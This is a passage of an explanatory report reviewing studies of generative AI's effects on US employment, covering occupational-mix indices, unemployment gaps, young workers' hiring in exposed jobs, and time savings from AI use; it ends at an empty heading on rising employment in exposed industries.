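If AI is replacing people in some occupations and not others, the mix of occupations should change. The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, has tracked that mix since October 2025 using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate.

The Lab measures change with a dissimilarity index. It adds up the change in each occupation's share of all workers between a starting month and a later month, ignoring whether the share rose or fell, and halves the total. Here is an invented economy with three occupations.

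| | Share at the start | Share later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 20% | 17% | 3 |
| Programmers | 10% | 9% | 1 |
| Care workers | 70% | 74% | 4 |

The differences add up to 8, and the index is half of that, 4, because each worker who moves is counted twice, as a loss to one occupation and a gain to another. An index of 4 means that 4 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

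The Lab tracks the index from November 2022 and compares it with its path from two earlier starting points, 1984 for office computers and 1996 for the commercial internet. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, which shares authors with the first report, finds that after 33 months the mix of jobs had changed marginally faster than in the earlier periods, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that between 2019 and 2024 the mix changed faster than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when Americans left farms for factories and later for offices.

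It is only mildly reassuring that generative AI has matched the pace of computers and the internet, because both took decades to transform workplaces. A technology that eventually changed most jobs could have shown a similar pace in its third year.

The index can also miss substantial losses. If exposed occupations employ 20 percent of workers, and AI eliminates one in twenty of those jobs without the workers finding other work, total employment falls by 1 percent, or about 1.6 million jobs in the United States. Exposed occupations then make up 19 of every 99 remaining jobs, or 19.2 percent, so the index moves by only 0.8 points, which ordinary shifts between occupations could easily hide. If firms stopped hiring 23-year-old programmers and kept on more 50-year-old ones instead, the index would not move at all.

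The tracker also has measures that might catch what the index misses. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure have stayed steady. The Lab also gives each unemployed person the exposure score of their previous occupation. If AI were causing many layoffs, people from highly exposed jobs should make up a growing share of the unemployed, but the first report found no such pattern. Fortune (2026) reported early that year that people from highly exposed jobs weren't staying unemployed any longer than before, either.

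The Lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival. This update is more informative than the first because AI agents had come into ordinary use since then, but many firms had only had months to reorganise around them.

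The Lab's researchers accept that their method is coarse, comparing it to a detector that might miss a small fire on the stove but would notice if the house were burning down. The tracker so far provides good evidence against mass displacement, but it can't reliably detect smaller effects.

### Unemployment and pay in exposed occupations

Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI should reveal smaller effects than national statistics can. In work for the think tank EIG, Eckhardt and Goldschlag used five measures of exposure to look for a difference in unemployment. Three of the measures, including the one they preferred, showed no detectable difference, according to *AI and jobs, again*, on the economics blog Noahpinion. On the other two, exposed workers fared slightly worse, by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. An extension of the analysis into 2026, published by the Stanford research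 institute SIEPR, found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations, slightly less than the 0.85-point rise in the least exposed fifth.

In *Tracking employment changes in AI-exposed jobs* (2025), Stanford economist Bharat Chandar found no clear relative decline in employment in those jobs. Meng and Chen, two researchers at New York University, re-examine this and other null results in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026). They repeated a comparison of the most and least exposed quarters of occupations and found that employment had grown about 0.6 percent more in the most exposed quarter by early 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a relative loss of 4.9 percent to a relative gain of 6.3 percent.

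*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), the Anthropic study described earlier, found no clear change in the unemployment gap between the most exposed workers and those with no exposure. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that in July McCrory still saw no significant effect on the US labour market. Meng and Chen re-estimated the gap and found that it widened by 0.21 percentage points between late 2022 and January 2026, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.58. As a placebo test, they applied the same method to 2015–2019, when generative AI could not have been the cause, and found that the gap widened by 0.31 points. The smaller, later increase is therefore no reason to suspect that generative AI widened the gap.

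Even a precise unemployment rate would be a poor guide to the number of jobs lost, because most people don't stay unemployed for long. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of lost jobs lead to someone becoming unemployed, and that 45 percent of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month. Suppose AI eliminates 1,000 jobs a month for 39 months. On their assumptions, 250 people become unemployed each month, and the number unemployed because of AI levels off at about 556 (250 ÷ 0.45). By the end of the 39 months, 39,000 jobs have gone. Some of the people affected have found other work, perhaps at lower pay, and others have retired or were never hired.

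Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, used household-survey data from January 2010 to August 2025. They counted an occupation as exposed if the share of its tasks that appeared in Claude conversations was above the median. A standard difference-in-differences analysis put the effect on unemployment at 1.2 percentage points. That effect may not be real, because unemployment rates in the two groups had been moving differently for years before ChatGPT.

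To deal with this pre-trend, Chen and colleagues used a variant called synthetic difference-in-differences. They compared each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed occupations that had earlier followed a similar path, and measured how far the two diverged afterwards. The estimated effect on unemployment became negligible, but weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by an average of $89 in 2010 prices. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI made these workers more productive and that employers responded with higher pay.

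Part of the $89 may come from a change in how the survey records high earnings. Until April 2024, it capped recorded earnings at $2,884 a week. Since then, it has assigned the highest earners the average pay of the top 3 percent. That change raises recorded earnings mainly in well-paid occupations, which tend to be the exposed ones, and the sharpest rise came in 2024 and 2025. The change does not affect the unemployment result, but that estimate was either 1.2 points or almost zero, depending on how pre-trends were treated.

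### Young workers and new graduates

The clearest sign of trouble in household data is among people entering the workforce. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, January 2026), Atkinson and Yamco divided occupations into thirds by AI exposure and compared workers aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 55. The most exposed third includes secretaries, customer service representatives and supervisors of shop staff. Among young workers, that third's share of employment fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Employment rose or was roughly steady in every other combination of age and exposure.

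The survey interviews the same people repeatedly and records their moves in and out of work, so Atkinson and Yamco could also look for the reason for the decline. It came mainly because fewer people outside the labour force, such as students, were going straight into exposed occupations. Among young entrants to the most exposed occupations, the share who found work in their first month fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023. Young people already working in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to lose their jobs and become unemployed, and unemployed young people found work at much the same rate as other groups.

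This pattern is consistent with employers hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. The Budget Lab's data on the unemployed could miss such a change because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, not the one they want. A computer science graduate who worked in a café and cannot find a programming job counts as an unemployed café worker, with a low exposure score. Even a large increase in the number of such graduates would not raise measured exposure among the unemployed.

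The effect on the economy as a whole is small. Workers aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labour force, so a decline of 0.9 percentage points among them comes to 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.08 points. Atkinson and Yamco conclude that AI could have added at most 0.1 points to the national unemployment rate in this way. They also warn that something else linked to exposure, such as education, might explain the decline. Their sample is so small that they had to average over 12 months to reduce noise. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use much larger payroll records and find a wider gap, of 19 percent, for young workers in exposed jobs.

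If beginners are having trouble, the graduates of 2026 should be among the worst affected, since they were the first to look for work after AI agents had spread. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because each new class starts looking for work. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers, since a comparison with the previous spring would have shown a rise even if AI had no effect.

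Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment. Recent graduates' unemployment also didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then widened the definition to include the "sidelined unemployed", their term for people who said they wanted a job but weren't actively searching. This added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They also found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where remote work was more common, which other studies could mistake for an effect of AI.

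Another study of graduates, the US Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reached a gloomier conclusion. It compares graduates by degree subject and reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13 percent, among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. A finance graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data but has lower earnings in the Census Bureau's. Averages over all graduates also understate a problem confined to some subjects. If the hardest-hit subjects accounted for a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss in such a small group.

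### How many hours people spend using AI

Every quarter since late 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed American adults aged 18 to 64 online to measure how much work people do with AI. For their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the economists ask people who used generative AI for work in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. They set the time saved to zero for everyone else.

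According to Meng and Chen's summary of the survey, employed adults spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. Using it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours. In a 40-hour week, that is about 1 hour 40 minutes to 2 hours 30 minutes of use, and 34 to 53 minutes saved. The FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* notes that use and savings have both grown. These are averages over all workers, including those who don't use the technology. The St. Louis Fed's September 2026 post *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* calls take-up at work "widespread but shallow".

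These modest time savings help explain why AI's effect is hard to detect in the productivity figures. The share of time saved rose by 0.8 percentage points in about a year and a half, or roughly half a point a year. If workers had turned all the saved time into extra output, AI would have contributed about a quarter of the 2.1 percent growth in output per hour. If they spent some of it checking their work more carefully or taking longer breaks, the contribution would be smaller.

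The estimates rely on workers judging how long a task would have taken without AI, which is difficult. They also leave out AI that runs without an employee using it. When a chatbot answers a customer who would once have phoned a call centre, no worker reports using AI, and the person whose job it replaced is not in the survey's sample of employed people.

### What the null results can exclude

Meng and Chen work out which effects the null results rule out by comparing employment estimates with a deliberately extreme benchmark. The benchmark assumes that employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours AI saves, so a department of 45 people that saves 2.2 percent of its working time would lose one post.

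Meng and Chen's main example re-estimates the Budget Lab's comparison between exposed and less exposed occupations, from early 2022 to early 2026. Over the period they use, each hour spent with AI saved about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes. If employers cut jobs by exactly the time saved, employment would fall by about 0.36 percent for every one percent of working time spent using AI. Meng and Chen call this benchmark full conversion.

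They then need to know how much more the exposed occupations use AI. The time-use survey doesn't report this for detailed occupations, so they assume that the share of time an occupation spends using AI is proportional to its exposure score from Massenkoff and McCrory. Their results imply that the exposed group spends about 12.8 percentage points more of its time on AI than the comparison group. That is well above the national average for AI use because the assumption concentrates the hours in a limited set of occupations.

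Full conversion would therefore leave employment in the exposed group about 12.8 × 0.36, or 4.6 percent, lower relative to the other group. Meng and Chen's estimate is that it was 1.3 percent higher, but the confidence interval runs from 5.0 percent lower to 7.6 percent higher. A loss of 4.6 percent is just inside. Dividing the worst case in the interval by the difference in AI use gives the largest response compatible with the data, 5.0 ÷ 12.8, or 0.39. (Their full calculation adds up the effect occupation by occupation and uses logarithms, but for changes this small the simple version gives the same answer.)

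| | Budget Lab comparison | Chandar comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Period | early 2022 to early 2026 | late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Relative change in exposed employment | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | −5.0% to +7.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% |
| Largest response compatible with the data | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Response if every saved hour became lost employment | 0.36 | 0.35 |

In both comparisons, the largest response consistent with the data exceeds the benchmark, so neither can rule out full conversion of saved time into job losses. In a workforce of about 160 million, saved time of 1.4 to 2.2 percent corresponds to 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs. Two studies could correctly report finding no effect even if AI had eliminated a couple of million jobs. For comparison, employers publicly attributed about 142,000 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026.

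None of this is evidence that AI eliminated millions of jobs. In both comparisons, the best single estimate is that exposed occupations grew slightly faster than the others, and the data are just as compatible with AI having created jobs. Most offices are also unlikely to turn all the time saved into job cuts. An employer cannot easily cut one job because 45 people each save fifty minutes, and may not know that anyone has saved the time. Cheaper output can also bring in more customers.

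If the assumptions hold, the data exclude a response well above 0.39, in which employers cut far more labour than AI saved, because it would have left a visible gap. But several assumptions are doubtful, most importantly that AI hours are proportional to exposure. Meng and Chen find that, across 22 broad occupational groups, AI use rises with exposure only about 0.23 times as steeply as this assumption requires. If the same were true of detailed occupations, the exposed group's additional AI use would be far smaller than 12.8 points. The same employment data would be compatible with a response of 0.39 ÷ 0.23, or about 1.7, which is almost five times full conversion. Meng and Chen don't regard the figure for broad groups as a reliable guide to individual occupations, but it suggests that the null results may exclude even less than the table implies.

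They also assume that an hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation, although an hour of automated translation may well replace more labour than an hour of help with a legal brief. Another assumption is that AI in one occupation doesn't affect jobs in another, which would be wrong if displaced clerks took jobs in shops. Finally, they assume that nothing else linked to exposure pushed the two groups apart. Meng and Chen tested this partly by subtracting earlier trends. With trends starting in 2015, 2016 and 2017, the largest compatible response in the Budget Lab comparison was 0.38, 0.39 and 0.37 respectively, always slightly above the benchmark.

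With margins this thin, the result that the data "cannot exclude" full conversion is fragile. An earlier run of the 2015 version, which estimated the confidence interval from 499 random resamples of the data, did exclude it. The exclusion disappeared when Meng and Chen raised the number of resamples to almost two million. They also acknowledge that they chose several details of the method after seeing results. It would be unwise to treat 0.39 and 0.36 as meaningfully different. A more robust conclusion is that the uncertainty in the employment data is about as large as the effect AI would have had if all reported time savings had turned into job losses.

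A different dataset gives a similar result. Meng and Chen used the government's survey of employers to compare employment growth in 686 detailed occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. Among occupations in the same broad group with similar wages, more exposed ones grew slightly less, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Without the adjustment for broad groups, more exposed occupations clearly grew less. But a weaker version of this pattern had already appeared between 2016 and 2019, so the later one may partly continue an older trend.

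The margin of error would have to shrink by 51 to 64 percent for this dataset to rule out full conversion. Researchers can't achieve that by adding occupations, because the survey already covers nearly all of them. But null results will become more informative if people use AI more. If AI hours doubled and the confidence interval for the Budget Lab comparison stayed the same, the largest compatible response would fall from 0.39 to about 0.20, well below the benchmark. Another finding of no effect would then rule out full conversion, provided that someone had measured how many hours workers in each occupation actually spend using AI.

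## Payroll and employer records on young workers

Household surveys interview too few young people to track them by occupation. In a typical month, the US survey behind the unemployment rate includes 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and estimates for groups that small often jump by 20 percent or more within a month. Employers' records cover millions of workers but also have gaps, mainly in which firms they include and how much they record about each worker.

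### The gap in ADP's payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI may be reducing young people's employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They use records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample includes only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that ADP gaining or losing a client doesn't look like hiring or firing. It covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers under 70 each month.

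The study sorts occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' half-credit exposure score. Warehouse labourers, cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed fifth, registered nurses in the middle fifth and software developers in the most exposed.

Across all ages, the records show no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment trends in exposed and less exposed occupations diverged.

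| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | 89 |
| Three less exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

If employment in exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, it would also stand at 110. It stands at 89, which is 19 percent lower (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81), and this is the study's headline figure. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of young people's exposed jobs have disappeared.

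The gap can also widen when young people choose less exposed occupations over exposed ones. Suppose 57 of 100 young workers are in exposed occupations, roughly the share in the ADP data. If three of them had chosen less exposed jobs instead, the exposed group would fall from 57 to 54 and the other would rise from 43 to 46. The same calculation would then give a shortfall of 11 percent, although all 100 people have work. These switches don't explain everything in the ADP data, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9 percent while employment in every older age group grew.

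Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, much the same as in less exposed ones. A general slump in exposed occupations would have hurt these workers too, so the cause must be something that particularly affects beginners.

Although the shortfall is large for the young workers affected, it comes to at most 1.2 percent of all employment in the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and the gap of 21 points is in jobs held by 57 percent of them. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in national statistics.

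The gap has also kept growing, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, which is evidence against a temporary shock. But the growth hasn't sped up, even though AI agents came into ordinary use during that period. The gap widened by about 0.47 percentage points a month up to July 2025 and by about 0.36 points a month afterwards. This may be because employers need more than a year to reorganise around new tools, or because much of the gap has another cause.

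### Why the headline figure changed

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 percent, and the November 2025 version, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported 16 percent. Both figures measure something different from the later figure of 19 percent, so the three do not show a steady deterioration.

The older figures came from a regression that compares occupations within the same firm. Suppose a bank has a bad year and cuts its recruitment of junior analysts and of cleaners by the same proportion. In the raw comparison, the lost analyst jobs may look like an effect of AI exposure if the bank employs many analysts and few cleaners. The within-firm regression removes the effect of the bad year, which was the same for both groups, and measures only the difference between them.

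The authors now prefer the raw comparison because it requires no modelling choices. The within-firm estimate had also become less robust. For the 2026 revision they improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations, then reran the August 2025 specification on the new data. The estimated decline in the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (a log point is roughly one percent), which is too small to distinguish from zero. The decline in the second most exposed fifth grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. With looser rules about which firms to include, the declines are 6.8 and 11.3 log points, both distinguishable from zero.

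Within firms, young workers still seem to have lost ground in exposed occupations, but the most exposed occupations didn't fare worst. This fits poorly with a simple account in which more exposure means fewer jobs. In their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this sensitivity raises questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

Missing job titles also affect the raw figures. ADP has no title for about 30 percent of workers, so the study fills the gaps with the same person's earlier or later occupation where it can. Youth employment in the most exposed fifth fell either way, by 12 percent with the gaps filled and by 8 percent without. A third of the larger fall therefore depends on how the study handles missing titles.

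### Hiring, dismissals and pay

To find out whether the gap comes from dismissals or reduced hiring, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare each firm's workers from one month to the next, counting a worker's first appearance as a hire and a disappearance as a separation. They divide each twelve-month total by the size of the group a year earlier.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for all ages and levels of exposure, a combination that economists call a "low hire, low fire" labour market. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so the divergence came from hiring, not dismissals.

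Employers must keep hiring to maintain the number of workers aged 22 to 25, because workers soon age out of so narrow a band. If an occupation has 400 workers in this band, spread evenly across the four ages, 100 of them turn 26 each year, and perhaps another 80 quit. Employers must then hire 180 young people a year to keep the number at 400. If they hire 160, the group shrinks by 5 percent even though nobody has lost a job.

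This also points to an explanation unrelated to AI. Any general slowdown in hiring hurts people starting out, and it may hurt them most in exposed occupations, which more often require a degree and so hire more of their workers at 22 or later. Someone who became a warehouse labourer at 18 is already employed when the slowdown comes. However, the authors find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the second group is small and its figures are volatile.

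Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, although falling demand for young workers would normally push down their wages. An average can hide a fall in pay if firms stop recruiting lower-paid beginners and keep their better-paid staff, so the study also looks separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. It finds only small differences in both groups. Base salary excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, so the data could have missed some adjustment in pay.

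### Automating and complementary use

If AI is reducing young people's employment, the losses should be largest in jobs where AI does the work itself rather than helping workers do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which distinguish uses that automate work from those that complement it. For each age group, they run a single regression that includes both kinds of use and total use, so each estimate holds the other two measures constant.

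Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations that scored one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on automating use. The difference shrinks to 3.6 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and to less than one point for those over 50. Complementary use had no clear link to employment growth among young workers, but was associated with growth 2.4 points faster among people aged 41 to 49. Newer Claude data give similar results.

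This is the study's most direct evidence that AI plays a part, because rising interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that combination of age and type of use. But the Claude data date from 2025 and 2026, after much of the change in employment had taken place, so they can't establish whether automation or the change in employment came first. An office that has stopped recruiting juniors may well automate more of their work as a result. Claude's users are also unrepresentative of the workforce, as Yin and Ogut found. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for the same contrast in the public household survey. Their estimate pointed in the same direction but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

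Differences between states and regions are weaker evidence of AI's effect. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most relative to their labour force, and fell least in the states that use it least. By region, it fell about 21 percent in the West and 7 percent in the South. Heavy use of AI may explain these differences, but states that use a lot of AI also have many technology firms, which had other reasons to slow recruitment.

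### Interest rates, remote work and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and the pandemic had just disrupted office work. To test whether factors like these explain the gap, the study compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations with and without controls. Controlling for interest rates, for example, means comparing occupations about equally sensitive to them.

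The estimates below are for workers aged 22 to 25 and cover November 2022 to June 2026. They come from firms present in the data since 2018, the authors' primary sample for this purpose.

| Control | Gap between most and least exposed fifths, in points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −17.3 | −25.1 to −9.5 |
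| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| Interest rates, adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Accounting for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates barely changes the estimate. However, the sensitivity measure is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods, and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Excluding computer occupations leaves the estimate essentially unchanged, and excluding technology firms lowers it only slightly, so the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring spree isn't the main explanation either.

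The ADP study disagrees with research by Lambert and Schindler about the role of remote work. Using online professional profiles and job adverts, Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same specification on ADP's data and found the opposite, with AI exposure still predictive and remote work no longer so. One study defines "junior" by the seniority of the role and the other by age, which could explain some of the conflict, but nobody has shown that it does.

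Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap most, halving it to 9.1 points. With all the controls, the gap is 8.0 points and the interval includes zero. In the larger sample of firms present since 2021, all the controls together reduce the gap from 19.3 to 5.1 points. But the controlled estimates are so imprecise that their intervals also include the full uncontrolled gap, so they neither confirm an effect of AI exposure nor rule one out.

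The smaller estimate is better if education reflects a separate cause of lower hiring. School closures during the pandemic, for example, may have left new graduates less well prepared, and employers may have hired fewer of them as a result. Graduate occupations tend to be exposed to AI, so an analysis that ignored education would then count the effects of the closures as effects of AI.

Education could also be part of how AI affects jobs. Universities teach codified knowledge, which can be written down, and language models learn from text. If AI replaces beginners because they rely mainly on what they learned from books, graduate occupations will suffer most, and controlling for education will remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The larger figure would then be closer to the truth.

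One check on the second account used a language model to score 7,514 job titles for how much codified and tacit knowledge (the kind people gain through practice) each requires. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, as expected. But this relationship, too, was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, so the check is inconclusive.

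In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. The same split appears among workers up to age 30. A decline in graduates' preparation can't easily explain this. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with less difference between more and less exposed occupations, which fits a problem affecting graduate work in general. AI and that problem may well both be contributing.

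More data of the same kind wouldn't fully separate the effects of education and AI exposure, because almost no occupations have both a high share of graduates and little exposure to AI. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has a graduate share above 35 percent. The regression has to extrapolate to jobs that hardly exist, which is one reason its margin of error grows when it controls for education.

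During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020 at about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Some of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, but the gain had gone by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points or so came afterwards. A return to normal should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level, so the further fall is evidence against a purely temporary explanation, though not against a lasting one such as remote work or a decline in graduates' skills.

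### How far the ADP sample represents the country

The sample of ADP clients overrepresents manufacturers and wholesalers, underrepresents shops and restaurants, and has very few firms with fewer than ten employees. Its workers' occupations are also more exposed to AI than those of the national workforce. The study includes only firms that survived the whole period, which favors successful ones. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3 percent, compared with 3.1 percent nationally.

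The lack of small and new firms matters for the question of business dynamism. If young people who would once have joined large companies now work for startups, ADP's records would show the drop in hiring at large companies but not the new jobs at startups. Including firms that enter or leave the data gives similar results, but ADP's newer clients may still not represent new businesses in general.

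The paper also compares its findings with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey of households that currently runs to 2024, to see how well they generalise. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, with a confidence interval of −5.5 to +1.1. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, hardly changes this. Most of the difference between the two datasets comes from particular sectors.

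| Sector | Gap in ADP data | Gap in national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Manufacturing and other goods | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

In professional services, information and finance, ADP's payroll data and the national survey agree closely. These industries employ 34 percent of young workers in the ADP sample but 22 percent nationally, so ADP's overall figure gives them too much weight. In schools, hospitals and government, the national survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs.

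Part of the contrast may be an artefact of survey weighting. The Census Bureau revised its immigration estimates, which changed how many people each respondent in the 2024 survey represents, and it advises against comparing totals across years. Counting respondents without these weights raises the national gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. The 19 percent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole country. There is much stronger evidence that young people have lost ground in exposed jobs in white-collar industries. The estimate from the monthly household survey is unstable, with a gap of about 12 percent since mid-2025 that shrinks to 2 percent under a different method of averaging, according to Meng and Chen.

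### Census records of hiring

Government records cover far more employers than ADP does. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau, uses statistics that link individual workers to their employers. These statistics don't record occupations, so Tucker compared combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by how exposed their typical jobs are to AI. This measure is cruder than ADP's because an insurer's receptionist and programmer get the same score. Exposure also explains only a modest share of the differences in AI adoption, even when measured for individual firms, according to the Census Bureau.

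In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Reduced hiring was the main cause, and the pattern appears in most sectors. The 12 percent isn't directly comparable with ADP's 19 percent because the ages, periods and definitions of exposure differ, but both datasets show a decline, and this one doesn't have ADP's bias towards large firms.

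Hiring rates had largely recovered by early 2025, but Tucker attributes the recovery to a smaller base of young workers. A smaller base can raise the hiring rate even if the number of hires doesn't recover. Suppose an industry has 1,000 young workers and hires 200 more each quarter, a rate of 20 percent. If it later has 880 young workers and hires 176, the rate is again 20 percent, but 24 fewer people get jobs each quarter.

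The number of hires dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared, which is too early to strengthen the case that AI was responsible. As late as September 2023, fewer than 4 percent of US firms reported using AI, according to a U.S. Census Bureau survey. Employers could have held back hiring because they expected AI to take over junior tasks, but few would have been ready to do that within weeks. Tucker also finds some evidence that the trends for young workers had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

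Changes in interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025, or at most 3 percentage points if the decline is 12 percent. Tucker estimated how employment in each group of industries had responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy, then applied those responses to the changes that took place up to 2023. Exposed industries are not especially sensitive to monetary policy on average, and Tucker found no evidence that it caused the sudden drop in hires.

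Meng and Chen extended the comparison to the end of 2025 and checked whether anything similar had happened before AI. They measured how much worse young workers fared than people aged 35 to 44 in exposed industries, then compared that gap with the same gap in other industries. The changes below are in log points and cover the 21 states with data for the whole period.

| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
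|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Extra loss for the young in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The bottom row shows the extra loss for young workers in exposed industries. In the latest period, they did 22.5 points worse than young workers elsewhere, while older workers in exposed industries did 4.7 points worse than older workers elsewhere (4.6 using the table's rounded figures). The difference between these two gaps is 17.8 points.

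Young workers in the same industries had almost the same relative employment loss in 2001 and in 2008–09, before generative AI existed. These industries seem to cut back on beginners whenever hiring is weak. But both earlier recessions also reduced older workers' employment in exposed industries, while this time older workers' employment there rose slightly. The recent loss for young workers is well outside the range that Meng and Chen found for periods without a recession. Young workers have therefore had relative losses similar to those in past recessions while the economy grew, and the weak hiring of recent years could have caused them with or without AI.

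Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure labels among industries 999 times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. When any industry could receive any label, a gap that large appeared about 0.2 percent of the time. When labels could move only within a broad sector, such as finance or manufacturing, it appeared 12 percent of the time. The gap is hard to dismiss as chance, but it may have as much to do with which sectors the exposed industries are in as with AI exposure itself.

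Even the conclusion about hiring is less secure in these records than in ADP's, because it depends on which jobs are counted. A student who starts a job in January and leaves in February counts as a hire and a separation if the statistics include every job, but as neither if they include only people still employed at the end of the quarter. In Meng and Chen's figures, the loss of jobs is the same either way, but reduced hiring makes up about 20 percent of the combined effect of hires and separations when every job is counted, and about 60 percent under the end-of-quarter definition.

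### Rising employment in exposed industries

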